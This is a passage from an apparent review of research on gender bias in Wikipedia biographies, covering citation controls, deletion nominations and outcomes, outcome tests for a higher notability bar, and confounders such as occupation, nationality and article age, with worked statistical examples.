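| Highly cited | 500 | 100 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
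| Less cited | 500 | 10 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Among these 2,000 professors, women are less likely than men to have an article overall, but more likely within both the highly cited and less cited groups. This happens because more-cited professors are more likely to have an article, and women tend to have fewer citations. Researchers using the same data will therefore report a deficit for women if they ignore citations and an advantage if they control for them.

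Controlling for career differences can reverse the measured gender gap. Venus used a regression to estimate the chance that an economist without an article would get one in a given year. Without controls, women were about 0.1 percentage points less likely than men to get one. With publications, citations, honours and seniority held constant, they were about 0.2 points more likely.

The case for controlling for citations is that Wikipedia's editors use them. Adams et al. collected 6,323 discussions about whether to delete an article on an academic, and almost exactly half mentioned the h-index or citations. A comparison that tests whether editors apply their own criteria evenly to women and men has to hold those criteria constant.

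The argument against controlling for citations is that bias may itself lower women's citation counts. Adams et al. note that some scholars cite women less because they are women, that women may cite their own work less, that women publish less in the top journals, other things equal, and that citation databases often leave out books. A researcher who controls for citations then compares an under-cited woman with a less accomplished man. Adams et al. control for the h-index anyway and call the result "scientifically conservative", meaning that the true gap is probably larger.

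The same objection applies to the biologists. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Publish Less and Are Cited Fewer Times Than Their Male Peers* (2026) covers the same 5,825 professors and reports that the women publish less per year and appear more often in lower-impact journals. Dolan notes that female academics typically have heavier teaching loads and fewer research resources. Those conditions reduce what a woman publishes, which is a different problem from colleagues ignoring her published work. An editor who follows the record treats her evenly in both cases, but the record is wrong only when colleagues have ignored her work.

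Suppose that in the invented discipline the whole citation gap came from biased citing, and the women's work was as good as the men's. The fair comparison would then be 9.2% for women with 11% for men, and women would be worse off. The editors would still not be the cause, since they favoured women at each level of citations. If instead citations measured achievement perfectly, the fair comparison would be within each row. If only part of the citation gap is bias, the answer lies somewhere between, and none of these studies can show where.

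Where women have fewer citations and citations help people get articles, controlling for citations moves the estimate in women's favour. This control shrank women's deficit among sociologists. Among biologists, women were ahead before any control, so controlling for citations can't be the cause of their lead. Controlling for rank also moves the estimate in women's favour if universities promote women too slowly, because it compares stronger women with weaker men.

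The German results are less sensitive to this dispute. The numbers of published articles and awards did not predict who had a biography, so holding them constant can't have changed the estimate for women by much. Each press article did raise the odds, but only by a factor of 1.005, so it would take about 140 to double them. The type of institution mattered far more. Professors at universities of applied sciences, which concentrate on practical training, had less than a fifth of the odds of those at other universities.

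Press coverage is also a flawed control, because it can result from having an article as well as lead to one. Venus tested this with a tool that helps editors translate articles. In 2019 the tool began to offer Google's translations in six languages, at different dates. She used those dates to predict when economists with an English article would get one in each of the other languages, and compared their mentions in that language's news. Having an article led to about two extra mentions a year. Controlling for press coverage therefore removes some of an article's effect, and may also remove part of any gender difference.

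## Nominations for deletion

A count of existing articles doesn't show whether a woman lacks one because nobody wrote it or because editors deleted it. Deletions are worth studying separately because most contested ones leave a public record of the nomination, the arguments and the decision. Women's biographies make up a larger share of nominations than of all biographies, but nominated biographies of women are kept more often than those of men. Researchers disagree about why women's biographies are overrepresented among nominations and what their higher survival rate means.

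### How editors delete an article

English Wikipedia has several ways to delete an article (Huq and Ciampaglia, *Survival of the Notable*, 2025). Administrators, who are editors with extra powers, can remove an article at once if it is vandalism or meets another criterion on a list of uncontroversial ones. This is called speedy deletion. An editor who expects no opposition can propose a deletion without a debate, and a similar procedure covers biographies of living people that cite no sources. Doubtful cases go to a page called Articles for Deletion.

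An editor nominates an article for deletion and gives a reason, often that the subject fails the notability test. For about a week, anyone may comment and recommend an outcome. An administrator then reads the discussion and closes it. The article may be kept, deleted, merged into another article, or replaced with a redirect that sends readers to a different page. If editors cannot agree, the article stays.

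Geiger and Ford (2011), in *Participation in Wikipedia's Article Deletion Processes*, found that a relatively small number of long-standing users dominated these processes, so their habits could affect the figures.

The deletion route matters when judging a case. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi opens *Ms. Categorized* with an article on Donna Strickland that someone flagged for speedy deletion within six minutes of its creation in March 2014. The stated reason was copyright infringement, as Bayer (2021) points out in *Gender bias and statistical fallacies, disinformation and mutual intelligibility*, a review in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper for editors. Tripodi instead presents the deletion as a judgement that Strickland was not notable enough. Later rejections of drafts about Strickland did concern notability.

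### Tripodi's two comparisons

Tripodi first spent hundreds of hours at 15 edit-a-thons in 2016 and 2017 and interviewed 33 people, who told her that editors often nominated new articles on women for deletion within hours. She then collected the 22,174 biographies of women and men that she could identify among the nominations from January 2017 to February 2020.

She first compared women's share of nominations with their share of all biographies. Women were 16.83% of biographies at the start of the period and 18.25% at the end, but about a quarter of those nominated. The largest difference she reports was in April 2017, when women were 41% of nominated biographies and 16.93% of existing ones.

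Tripodi also found that editors kept about 25% of the nominated women's biographies and 17% of the men's. She calls a kept article "miscategorized" because keeping it means that the subject was notable and the nomination was a mistake. On this reading, editors mistakenly nominate notable women's biographies more often than notable men's.

She also lists four months in which women's rate of miscategorization was twice men's. Bayer objects that picking out individual months comes close to p-hacking, which means running many tests and reporting only the significant results. With 38 months, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The objection doesn't apply to the overall difference between 25% and 17%, which is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

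### New biographies or all biographies?

The gap between 41% and 17% is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Editors mostly nominate new articles, and women's share of new biographies is higher than their share of existing ones, partly because of the campaigns to write about women. A fairer comparison would be between the 41% and women's share of the biographies that were at risk of nomination.

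Suppose editors write 1,000 biographies in a month and nominate 100 of them for deletion, 41 about women and 59 about men. Whether the 41 nominations suggest gender bias depends on how many of the 1,000 biographies are about women.

| Women's share of new biographies | Women's biographies nominated | Men's biographies nominated | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 41 of 170 (24.1%) | 59 of 830 (7.1%) | 3.4 |
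| 30% | 41 of 300 (13.7%) | 59 of 700 (8.4%) | 1.6 |
| 40% | 41 of 400 (10.3%) | 59 of 600 (9.8%) | 1.0 |

Tripodi doesn't give women's share of new biographies, but the overall counts allow a rough estimate. If English Wikipedia had 1.5 million biographies in January 2017 and added about 64,000 a year, the 2025 rate, then about 29% of those added must have been biographies of women for women's overall share to rise as it did. The April 2017 ratio would then be about 1.7, still a clear excess.

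Over the whole period, though, women were only about 25% of nominations. If every nomination was for a new article, women's biographies were slightly less likely than men's to be nominated. If nominations were spread evenly across old and new articles, women's were about 1.6 times as likely. Tripodi did not record how old each article was, so we can't tell from her data where the true ratio lies between these two figures.

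Bayer's review compares Tripodi's result with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to those that rejected most applicants. Bayer faults Tripodi for not controlling for any factor that could have a similar effect. *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions* (XOR'easter and Bayer, 2023) mentions the age of articles and the experience of the editors who write them. Edit-a-thons bring in beginners to write about women, and beginners write weaker articles, which other editors may nominate in good faith even when the subject deserves an article.

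Even *The Signpost* got the comparison wrong. A month after Bayer's review, *Vive la différence!* (Smallbones, 2021) described Tripodi's finding as a comparison of women and "similar" men. A reader correctly objected that the paper contained no such comparison, but Smallbones refused to change the wording.

Tripodi did not reply in the comments on Bayer's review. One commenter, Andy Mabbett, wrote that he had emailed her about factual errors four weeks earlier and had received only an automatic message. He objected to her account of Lois K. Alexander Lane, a fashion designer who founded two museums. Tripodi wrote that an editor had pushed Lane's biography out of the encyclopedia although it had seven credible sources. According to Mabbett, the biography was a draft that had never been in the encyclopedia, and its seven citations were to two sources.

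### What a high survival rate means

Editors kept a larger share of the nominated women's biographies than of the men's, and researchers have interpreted this kind of result in opposite ways. Adams et al., who studied deletion discussions about academics, treated a higher deletion rate for women as evidence of bias and did not find one. Tripodi treats a lower deletion rate for women as evidence of bias. If both interpretations were valid, any difference between the rates would be evidence that editors were biased.

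Each reading assumes that one stage of the process is fair. Tripodi assumes that the discussions reach the right answer, so a kept article means the nomination was wrong. Adams et al. were looking for bias in the discussions themselves. The higher survival rate of women's articles is evidence against the nominators only if the discussions treat women and men alike, and Tripodi's own fieldwork gives a reason to doubt that. Women in Red has a bot that alerts its members when someone nominates an article from their network, and members then improve the article or argue for keeping it. Most men's biographies probably have no such group defending them, so women's articles could survive more often even if the nominators were even-handed.

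Tripodi anticipates the related objection that more decisions to keep mean that the system works. She answers that each rescue takes up volunteers' time, and that many of the editors she interviewed found the discussions so hostile that they stayed away. One prominent member of Women in Red told her that she mostly wrote about dead women because they were less likely to "get noticed". Nominations have these effects whatever the nominators' motives.

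### Comparing articles of the same age

Huq and Ciampaglia dealt with the age problem by using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. For each age in days, it calculates the proportion of articles not yet nominated that editors nominate that day. It therefore compares a week-old article about a woman with week-old articles about men, not with fifteen-year-old ones. The study's data covered 1,975,779 biographies, including deleted ones, and 84,366 first nominations from January 2001 to November 2023.

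Their model gives the risk of nomination at age *t* as λ₀(*t*) × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …), where λ₀(*t*) is the baseline risk at that age and each X is a trait of the article or its subject, with coefficient β. The coefficient for women was 0.23, so at any given age an article about a woman was 26% more likely to be nominated than one about a man (*e*^0.23 ≈ 1.26). The model also controlled for the year of creation and whether the subject was living, recently dead or historical (born before 1907).

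Editors nominated biographies of historical people for deletion at about a fifth of the rate for living people, and men's biographies include many more historical people. Women were the subjects of 25.5% of nominated biographies, compared with 19.8% of all biographies and 24.9% of biographies of living people. Most of the raw excess therefore disappears when nominations are compared with biographies of living people. Among people of the same status, women's risk of nomination was still higher than men's, by 20% for the living, 31% for the recently dead and 78% for historical people.

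The newness of women's articles therefore explains only part of the excess in nominations. Beginners recruited by recent campaigns can't fully explain it either, because the excess already existed in articles created by 2006, nine years before Women in Red began.

Other differences could account for the remaining 26%. Huq and Ciampaglia did not control for occupation, the quality of the sources or the author's experience. Occupation could matter a lot, since men's biographies include far more athletes. Smallbones mentions that all Olympic athletes had easy notability requirements. If editors rarely nominated athletes for that reason, men's overall nomination rate would be lower even if editors treated comparable men and women the same.

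By their account, their data are also missing 68% of the entries nominated for deletion. Many of the missing articles were probably deleted, since the method needs a Wikidata entry for each person, and people whose articles were deleted may not have one. That would help explain why 42% of their nominated biographies survived, compared with 19% of Tripodi's. They also counted discussions without a consensus as decisions to keep, which raises their survival rate. If the missing articles are more often about men than the ones they found, the true gender difference is smaller than 26%.

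### Where nomination and outcome diverge

In these data, as in Tripodi's, women's biographies did worse than men's at the nomination stage but better in the discussion. The outcome percentages in the table are based on the 80,480 nominations for which Huq and Ciampaglia give a result.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, including deleted ones | 390,962 | 1,584,817 |
| Nominated | 5.5% | 4.0% |
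| Nominated, then deleted | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| Nominated, then kept | 47.6% | 41.7% |
| Nominated, then merged or redirected | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Deleted, as a share of all biographies | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Deletion discussions offset part of the gender gap in nominations. Without controls, women's biographies were 38% more likely than men's to be nominated but 22% more likely to be deleted in the end. Discussions that ended in deletion took longer when the subject was a woman, which Huq and Ciampaglia take as a sign of greater dispute. They cite Martini's similar finding that debates about women's biographies on the German Wikipedia were longer and more controversial.

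The contrast is sharper for merged biographies. About 20% of the women's biographies that editors merged or redirected went to an article about a man, while fewer than 2% of the men's went to an article about a woman. Huq and Ciampaglia suggest that this is because Wikipedia often portrays women as the partners or relatives of notable men. The finding concerns only about 270 women, and their sources may also describe them this way.

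### Judging academics "too soon"

Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023) tested more directly whether editors hold women and men to the same standard. In *“Too Soon” to Count?*, they studied 843 academics whose biographies editors had nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. They used commercial software to score each person's presence in the news, then compared the scores of people whose articles editors kept with those of people whose articles editors deleted. Among white men, the kept group had significantly higher scores. Among white women, and among men and women of colour, they found no significant difference. They concluded that editors applied the notability rules unevenly.

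XOR'easter and Bayer reject that conclusion, mainly because news mentions are not among the criteria of the professor test and because a difference can exist without being statistically significant. The sample had 419 white men but only 69 women of colour, so the same gap could be significant for white men but not for women of colour. The gap between the median scores of kept and deleted articles was larger for women of colour than for white men.

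The study's title refers to a label that editors use when a person may become notable later. Huq and Ciampaglia summarise Lemieux and colleagues as finding that women with high media coverage were more likely to lose their articles on this ground, which was not true of men. But the label comes from an informal essay, not a rule. David Eppstein, a computer scientist and Women in Red member whom the study quotes, says the label is never his actual reason for favouring deletion, and that he adds it to encourage editors to look again in a few years. For example, editors deleted the poet Tonya Foster's article in 2017, and someone recreated it without complaint in 2020, the year she received an endowed chair.

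### Topics that interest women

Worku, Bipat and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Systematic Bias through Article Deletions on Wikipedia from a Behavioral Perspective*, asked whether editors target subjects associated with women, not only women themselves. They took keywords from magazines with mostly male or mostly female readers, matched them to Wikipedia articles, searched the deletion records and found no systematic bias. For the 2014 keywords, editors had nominated up to 4.8% of the women's-magazine articles for discussion and up to 3.6% of the men's. For the 2004 keywords, speedy deletion affected up to 11.0% of the men's topics, against 3.9% of the women's.

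This is weak evidence about biographies, which were only 11.4% of the deleted or nominated articles. The published keyword lists for 2004 also put "Lipstick" and "Lancôme" under men's magazines and "Baseball" and "Barbell" under women's, so the headings are probably swapped. If the same mistake affected the counts, the direction of the differences would reverse.

### How much deletion adds to the gap

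Tripodi argues that deletions seriously hinder efforts to close the gap. She notes that women's share of biographies fell from 17.90% to 17.53% in one week of February 2018, and says it took seventeen months to recover. Deletion discussions cannot have caused this fall, because in an encyclopedia of 1.5 million biographies it would require the loss of more than 6,000 women's articles, and editors were nominating about 150 a month. A change in the Wikidata entries used to calculate the percentage is a much more likely cause.

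Deletion discussions have little total effect on women's share of biographies. Restoring all 9,432 women's biographies that Huq and Ciampaglia count as deleted, and none of the men's, would raise that share by about 0.4 percentage points. Even if their data included only a third of the deletions, the rise would be a little over one point. Adams et al. reached a similar conclusion about sociologists, writing that "women are less likely to appear in the first place".

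These figures leave out speedy deletions and drafts that reviewers decline before publication. Worku and colleagues suggest the declined drafts as a subject for later research.

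## Does greater fame among the women included show a higher bar for women?

Wikipedia keeps public records of deleted articles, but not of women whom editors never wrote about. Wagner and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid this problem by studying only people who had articles. The women were slightly more famous than the men, which the researchers took as evidence of a glass-ceiling effect, meaning that women need more fame than men to get an article.

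Other researchers have repeated this conclusion. Huq and Ciampaglia write that it implies editors may unintentionally apply a stricter notability threshold to women, though they doubt that such measures of fame fully capture notability.

### The argument

The reasoning has three steps:

1. If editors set a higher bar for women, they will turn away the least famous women. Fewer women will have articles, and those who do will be more famous on average than the men.
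2. The women who have articles are more famous on average than the men.
3. So the bar is probably higher for women.

Wagner and colleagues also predict that if women face a higher bar, their share will be lowest among "local heroes", the people covered in only one or a few language editions. A world-famous person clearly deserves an article, but editors have to use their judgement about a minor figure, which leaves more room for bias.

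Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2 by logic alone. It is convincing only if little besides a higher bar for women could make the women with articles more famous than the men.

### The evidence on fame

Wagner and colleagues measured fame mainly by the number of language editions with an article about the person. Their data, from 2014, covered 590,741 people with English biographies, 14.7% of them women. They used a regression for counts, which estimates the factor by which each trait multiplies a person's expected number of editions. With profession and birth decade held fixed, the factor for being a woman was 1.13. If a man could expect articles in four editions, a woman with the same profession and birth decade could expect about four and a half. Some professions had much larger effects. Being a philosopher multiplied the expected number of editions by 4.70, and being a journalist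 multiplied it by 0.37.

The prediction about local heroes, people with an article in exactly one edition, also held for those born since 1900. Among these local heroes, there were 5.62 men for every woman, compared with 4.94 when the researchers shuffled the gender labels at random, the same as in the whole group. 45% of the men and 40% of the women were in only one edition. Wagner and colleagues write that women were about 14% less likely to be local heroes than chance would predict, but their figures imply 12%, because the number of men per woman is what was 14% higher.

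For people born before 1900, the evidence conflicts. Men were again overrepresented among people with biographies in only one language edition (13.28 men per woman, against 11.73 expected by chance). But in the regression, women appeared in about 4% fewer editions than men of the same profession and birth decade, so the researchers don't claim a glass ceiling for this group.

Both results can be right if the women born before 1900 tended to have professions whose members appear in many editions. Among people born in that period, royalty appeared in about 3.2 times as many editions as people with no specific profession, artists in 2.3 times as many, and politicians in 1.07 times as many. A group with many princesses and few politicians would have a high average even if each princess appeared in slightly fewer editions than a comparable prince.

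The same problem could affect the 1.13 figure, because the professions are broad. The regression puts all artists in one class and all athletes in another, so it treats a film star and a sculptor known in one town as having the same profession. If women in the artist class were more often film stars than the men were, they would seem more famous than men of the same profession.

The researchers also used a measure from outside Wikipedia, Google Trends. They searched for the full names of a random sample of 5,245 people born between 1900 and 2000, and counted the countries and months in which searches for each name exceeded a minimum set by Google. Searches for the women exceeded it in an average of 1.93 countries, compared with 1.51 for the men, though the median was zero for both. Searches for the women also exceeded it in slightly more months (32 versus 30), but that difference could be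 due to chance.

These comparisons do not control for profession or birth year. Wagner and colleagues point out that the women on Wikipedia were born more recently on average than the men, and that people born recently may have attracted more searches between 2004 and 2015. Gender explained only about 0.1% of the variation in either measure.

### Why an average doesn't reveal the bar

The bar may be the same for everyone even if the women with articles are more famous than the men. Suppose fame has three levels, and editors write about every man and woman who reaches level 1.

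| Fame level | Men with an article | Women with an article | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Average level | 1.5 | 1.8 | |

The women are more famous on average, and men are overrepresented at the lowest level, just as in the Wikipedia data. But the editors treated everyone alike, so the difference comes from how many women and men reached each level before any editor made a decision.

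Wagner and colleagues suggest three causes for the greater fame among the women included, and two of them could produce it even if editors applied one standard to everybody. Men may be more inclined to write articles about themselves, which would add little-known men. Little-known women may also have less published about them, which would leave editors without sources. Only the third cause, that people favour members of their own group and most editors are men, involves editors treating comparable women and men differently.

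Statisticians have studied this problem for decades in research on discrimination. The economist Gary Becker proposed a method now called the outcome test. If a bank's minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably held minority applicants to a higher standard. Researchers have used the test on policing, lending and scientific publication, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018). The glass-ceiling argument has the same form, with an article in place of the loan and fame in place of repayment.

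The weakness of the test is known as infra-marginality. A bar affects the people who only just pass or only just fail, but an average also includes everyone who passed easily. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a hypothetical example about police searches. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the others a 75% chance. For black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance. They find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the black drivers, which looks like a lower bar for searching black drivers, although the bar is the same. Using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they show that the problem can mislead researchers in practice.

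Gaebler and Goel (2024) prove in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that, under one assumption, a group faces a higher bar if its members are accepted less often and those accepted also do better. On Wikipedia, the test would show a higher bar for women if they were less likely than men to have an article and the women with articles were more famous than the men with articles. The assumption is that women's share of all candidates, with or without articles, either only rises or only falls as fame increases.

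Without this assumption, the combined test can fail too. Gaebler and Goel describe a hypothetical bank that lends to everybody with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and borrowers in the second group repay more often (67% against 62%). The bank doesn't discriminate, but the test would find discrimination against the second group because that group's chances of repaying are more spread out.

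The 2014 data on fame cover only people with articles, so they contain no acceptance rates. The closest substitute is a comparison with lists of notable people, published by Wagner and three colleagues in 2015, which found that women were slightly, but not significantly, more likely than men to be covered. Those lists are a poor guide to less famous women, but they do not show the lower acceptance rate for women that the test for a higher bar also requires.

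### Fewer editions as evidence of bias

Field and colleagues compared language editions in 2020 and got the opposite result. Women with English biographies had articles in 5.4 editions on average, compared with 6.1 for similar men matched to them. By the glass-ceiling argument, this would suggest that the bar was lower for women. Field and colleagues instead say that it can indicate underrepresentation, since readers of non-English Wikipedias are less likely to find the women. Articles about women were less available than articles about men in 63 languages and more available in 18.

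Some groups have articles in more language editions than comparable people. Field and colleagues say this could reflect a different kind of bias, such as a glass ceiling or "othering" (marking people out as departures from a social norm). Transgender women had articles in an average of 8.3 editions, against 5.5 for similar men, and non-binary people in 7.8, against 5.9. African American women averaged about half an edition more than comparable American men.

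If fewer language editions can mean neglect and more can mean a higher bar, then the number of editions alone can't show whether there is bias against a group. The two explanations also can't be treated as one, because a higher bar affects whether a person gets an article at all, while neglect affects whether editors in other languages then write one too.

A single bias can produce both patterns. Suppose three editions require fame levels of 1, 2 and 3 for men. Of 100 men, 60 are at level 1, 30 at level 2 and 10 at level 3, so they appear in 1.5 editions on average. Another 100 people, all women, have the same distribution of fame, but every edition requires one level more of them. The 60 women at level 1 get no article, the 30 at level 2 get one each, and the 10 at level 3 get two each. The 40 women with articles have an average fame level of 2.25, compared with 1.5 for the men, but they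 appear in only 1.25 editions on average. A researcher who used the number of editions to measure fame would conclude that these women were less famous than the men.

Editors decide how many language editions cover a person, so the number is a poor standard for judging editors. It also depends on how long an article has existed. The women's articles in the 2020 data were about 18 months newer than the men's, which gave editors in other languages less time to write their own versions. Field and colleagues also excluded dead people and stubs (very short articles), while the 2014 data included both. Any of these differences could explain why women had more editions in one study and fewer in the other.

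Each explanation can be tested. If editors set a higher bar for women, then among people with the same modest level of fame, measured outside Wikipedia, women should be less likely than men to have an article. If editors in other languages neglect women, women should have articles in fewer language editions than men whose English articles are equally old and who have had as much press coverage in those languages. Finding no gap would count against the explanation in either case. Neither study tested its own explanation this way.

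### Comparing the people left out

Studies of whole professions can test the bar more directly because they include people without articles. According to Bayer and Czarking0, Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar took a census of American biology professors and found that the women with articles had fewer publications and citations than the men, so they concluded that men face the higher bar.

The averages alone can't support that conclusion either. Female biology professors are more junior on the whole, so the women with articles could have fewer citations than the men even if the bar were the same. But women in the census were also more likely to have an article (9.4% against 7.5%), so both halves of the test proposed by Gaebler and Goel point to a higher bar for men. The assumption behind the test also looks reasonable here, because women's share of the professors falls with seniority, from 47% of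 assistant professors to 39% of associate professors and 30% of full professors, and it probably falls with citations too. The conclusion still depends on citations being a fair measure of women's work, which is disputed.

*Venus* has the most direct evidence that women once faced a higher bar, at least among economists. For economists with similar records, women's yearly chance of getting an article was about 0.2 percentage points lower than men's from 2001 to 2010. From 2011 to 2019 it was about 0.5 points higher, because campaigners were writing about women.

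Most of the articles in the 2014 data on fame were written before the campaigns had much effect. In 2014, female economists were still less likely to have an article than men with similar records. So Wagner and colleagues may have been right that the bar was higher for women at the time, at least in some fields, though their averages couldn't establish it.

### Links among people from 1750 to 1950

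Krivaa and Coscia looked for a higher bar for women in the links between biographies. They used people from 1750 to 1950 in the Pantheon list, which includes only people with pages in several languages. They dropped everyone without links to the others and everyone whose page they couldn't retrieve, which left 9,540 of the 32,901 people. Only 1,363 of those left were women.

They weighted each link by the number of times the text of one biography named the other person. They left the 78% of links where the name didn't appear in the main text out of their main analysis. For every other link, they calculated how likely it was to be noise, given how many mentions the biography made in total and how many the other person received. They then removed the links most likely to be noise. At the strictest setting, 52% of the women and 40% of the men still had at least one link.

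They conclude that editors include a woman only when she has stronger connections to other notable people than a man would need. They are again inferring a bar from the people who passed it, and other explanations are possible. Women in the main analysis received fewer links than men on average (4.1 against 5.1). Three mentions of someone whom few biographies mention are less likely to be noise than three mentions of Napoleon, so the method may rate women's links as stronger even if women faced no higher bar. A woman's biography that repeatedly mentions her husband would also produce a strong link.

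Krivaa and Coscia tried to check their interpretation by looking at biographies created in March, when Wikipedia's volunteers make a special effort every year to write about women, which should lower the bar. The gap between women and men was 5.5 percentage points for biographies created in March and 12.3 points for those created in other months. That fits their interpretation, but the March sample is probably small. If women's biographies were spread evenly over the year, only about 100 would date from March, and a percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference between March and the other months could easily be due to chance.

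The gap also disappeared among biographies created from 2020 onwards. The researchers see this as promising, but warn that editors may just have run out of famous men to add, since the pool of people from 1750 to 1950 is fixed.

A higher bar would also be hard to detect in their sample, because people with pages in several languages are mostly well above it, and those whom editors might accept or reject are largely missing. Wagner and colleagues declined to claim a glass ceiling for three quarters of these years, because women born before 1900 had fewer language editions than comparable men.

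In *The Glass Door of Wikipedia's Notable People*, a blog post about the study, Coscia acknowledges that the results should be taken with "a grain of salt" and inherit any bias in Pantheon. He writes that a true test would compare the CVs of women Wikipedia left out with those of men it included, but he considers this impossible for historical figures because the surviving archives are themselves biased towards men.

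## Comparing women with similar men

Researchers who study only people with Wikipedia articles don't have to work out whom editors left out, but they do have to account for differences between the women and men in occupation, country, era and the date their articles were created. Each of these confounders can create a gap between women's and men's articles that editors did not cause, or hide one that they did.

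### What distorts a raw comparison

Occupation is the most obvious confounder. In the 2014 data that Graells-Garrido and colleagues used, women were 8.9% of the athletes, 25.1% of the artists, 35.2% of the royalty and 1.7% of the military figures. The imbalance is still large. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, found that women were 28.7% of the people with a recorded gender but only 11.2% of physicists and 10.1% of mathematicians. (Wikidata includes many people who have no Wikipedia article.)

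Differences in profession can create a gap between women and men even when gender has no effect. The 2014 figures imply about 16,800 female athletes and 20,000 female artists, against 171,000 male athletes and 59,700 male artists. Artists were therefore 54% of the women in these two groups and 26% of the men. In the regression by Wagner and colleagues (2016), artists appeared in about 1.5 times as many language editions as athletes. If every athlete were in two editions and every artist in three, whatever their gender, the women would average 2.54 editions and the men 2.26, a lead of about 13% for women. That is as large as the lead the researchers reported for women after controlling for profession.

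Nationality matters because editors favour people from their own countries. Eom, Aragón and colleagues (2014), in *Interactions of cultures and top people of Wikipedia*, ranked historical figures by how central their articles were in the network of links. Of the top 100 in the English edition, 47 were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. In the Hindi edition, 56 of the top 100 were born in India.

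Women's share of biographies also depends on where people come from. Klein and Konieczny (2015), in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space*, sorted people in Wikidata into nine cultural regions and found shares from about 12% to 27%. Among countries, Sweden ranked first and South Korea second, both at about 34%, even though South Korea was 117th on the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality. Klein and Konieczny suspected that East Asian editions have more celebrities, a group with a higher share of women. They counted someone as a celebrity if a word such as "actor", "singer" or "player" appeared near the start of the article. Across seven editions, women's odds of being a celebrity were nearly four times men's, which suggests that differences in occupation explain part of the difference between countries.

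Occupation and nationality can also combine to affect how famous a person appears. Yu and colleagues point out that American football stars such as Tom Brady are prominent in English Wikipedia but have articles in too few languages to get into their Pantheon list of globally famous people. A group of men with many such players will look obscure if a researcher measures fame by the number of language editions.

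Wagner and colleagues did not control for nationality, which could affect their finding that women were in more editions than men. A Swede with an English article probably has a Swedish one too, while an American may have only the English one. If the women with English articles came from non-English-speaking countries more often than the men did, they would be in more editions for that reason alone. Klein and Konieczny's figures make this plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Klein and Konieczny also found that in the Nordic, East Asian and South Asian languages, women made up a larger share of the people covered in only one edition than of those covered in several. This is the reverse of the pattern that Wagner and colleagues interpreted as a higher bar for women.

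The era in which people lived is a confounder because women are a larger share of biographies of more recent people. In the data of Wagner and colleagues, women were 7.8% of people born before 1900 and 16.8% of those born later. Graells-Garrido and colleagues found a death date in the infobox, the summary table at the top of many articles, for 33% of men and 19% of women. They attribute the gap to many of the women still being alive. When Wagner and colleagues split the same data at 1900, men born before 1900 still had a death date more often than women born before 1900. They suggest a different explanation for this gap, that earlier generations documented women's lives less well.

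An article's age can affect its length, its links and the number of language editions it appears in. In the comparison by Field and colleagues, the women's articles were about 18 months newer than the men's. The men's articles were 128.7 months old on average and appeared in 6.1 language editions, or one for every 21 months. At that rate, men's articles as old as the women's would appear in 5.2 editions, and the women's appeared in 5.4. By this rough calculation, the difference in age could account for the whole gap in language editions. The calculation probably overstates the effect of age, since an article may gain most of its other versions early, and some of those versions may be older than the English one.

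### Splitting, regression and matching

The simplest remedy is to split the biographies into groups and compare women with men inside each group. Graells-Garrido and colleagues compared article lengths by occupation and found that women's articles were significantly longer than men's among athletes and politicians, but significantly shorter among judges and office-holders.

Opposite results for politicians and office-holders are odd, because the two terms cover much the same people in ordinary speech. DBpedia assigns a person to one class or the other based on the article's infobox template, so the groups depend partly on which template an editor chose.

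Splitting also quickly leaves few people in each group. The 2014 data had about 139,000 women. Splitting them by 100 occupations, 10 birth decades and 50 countries creates 50,000 groups, with fewer than three women in each on average.

A regression avoids this by using all the biographies at once and estimating a separate effect for each trait, but the researcher has to assume what form the effects take. In separate regressions by Wagner and colleagues, being a woman multiplied the expected number of editions by 0.96 for people born before 1900 and by 1.12 for people born later. In their regression on everyone together, the factor should have fallen between the two, at about 1.10, but it was 1.13. This is probably because the model allowed birth decade only one steady effect, whereas in the separate regressions the number of editions fell with birth decade before 1900 and rose slightly after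 it. When a model fits one trait badly, some of the error can end up in the estimate for another, such as gender.

Matching needs no such assumption about form. The researcher pairs each woman with a similar man and compares only the pairs, or at least makes the two groups alike in some respect. Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés (2022) used a basic version in *Wikigender*. They took equal numbers of women and men from each occupation, 187,698 biographies in all, and tested whether a program could tell the two groups apart by their wording. "Footballer" was still one of the best signs that a biography was about a man, so the balancing probably left differences within sport. They say later work should also balance birth year and article length. Balancing birth year is sensible, but balancing length is doubtful, because differences in length may themselves result from editors treating women and men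 unequally.

### How Field and colleagues paired women with men

Field and colleagues did the most thorough matching. They started with 444,045 English Wikipedia biographies of living people, collected in March 2020. They identified each person's traits from category tags, the labels that editors put at the foot of an article, such as "1975 births" or "American novelists". The tags cover nationality, birth year, occupation, education, awards and much else, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance which traits mattered.

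They matched each woman in five steps:

1. They compared her tags with those of every man in the data.
2. They gave each man a score for the tags he shared with her, and rarer tags counted for more. "Living people" says nothing about how similar two people in this dataset are, while a tag that only fifty people have says a lot.
3. They corrected the score for the number of tags on the man's article.
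4. They chose the man with the highest score. The same man could be the match for up to ten women.
5. They dropped the pair if the two people had fewer than two tags in common.

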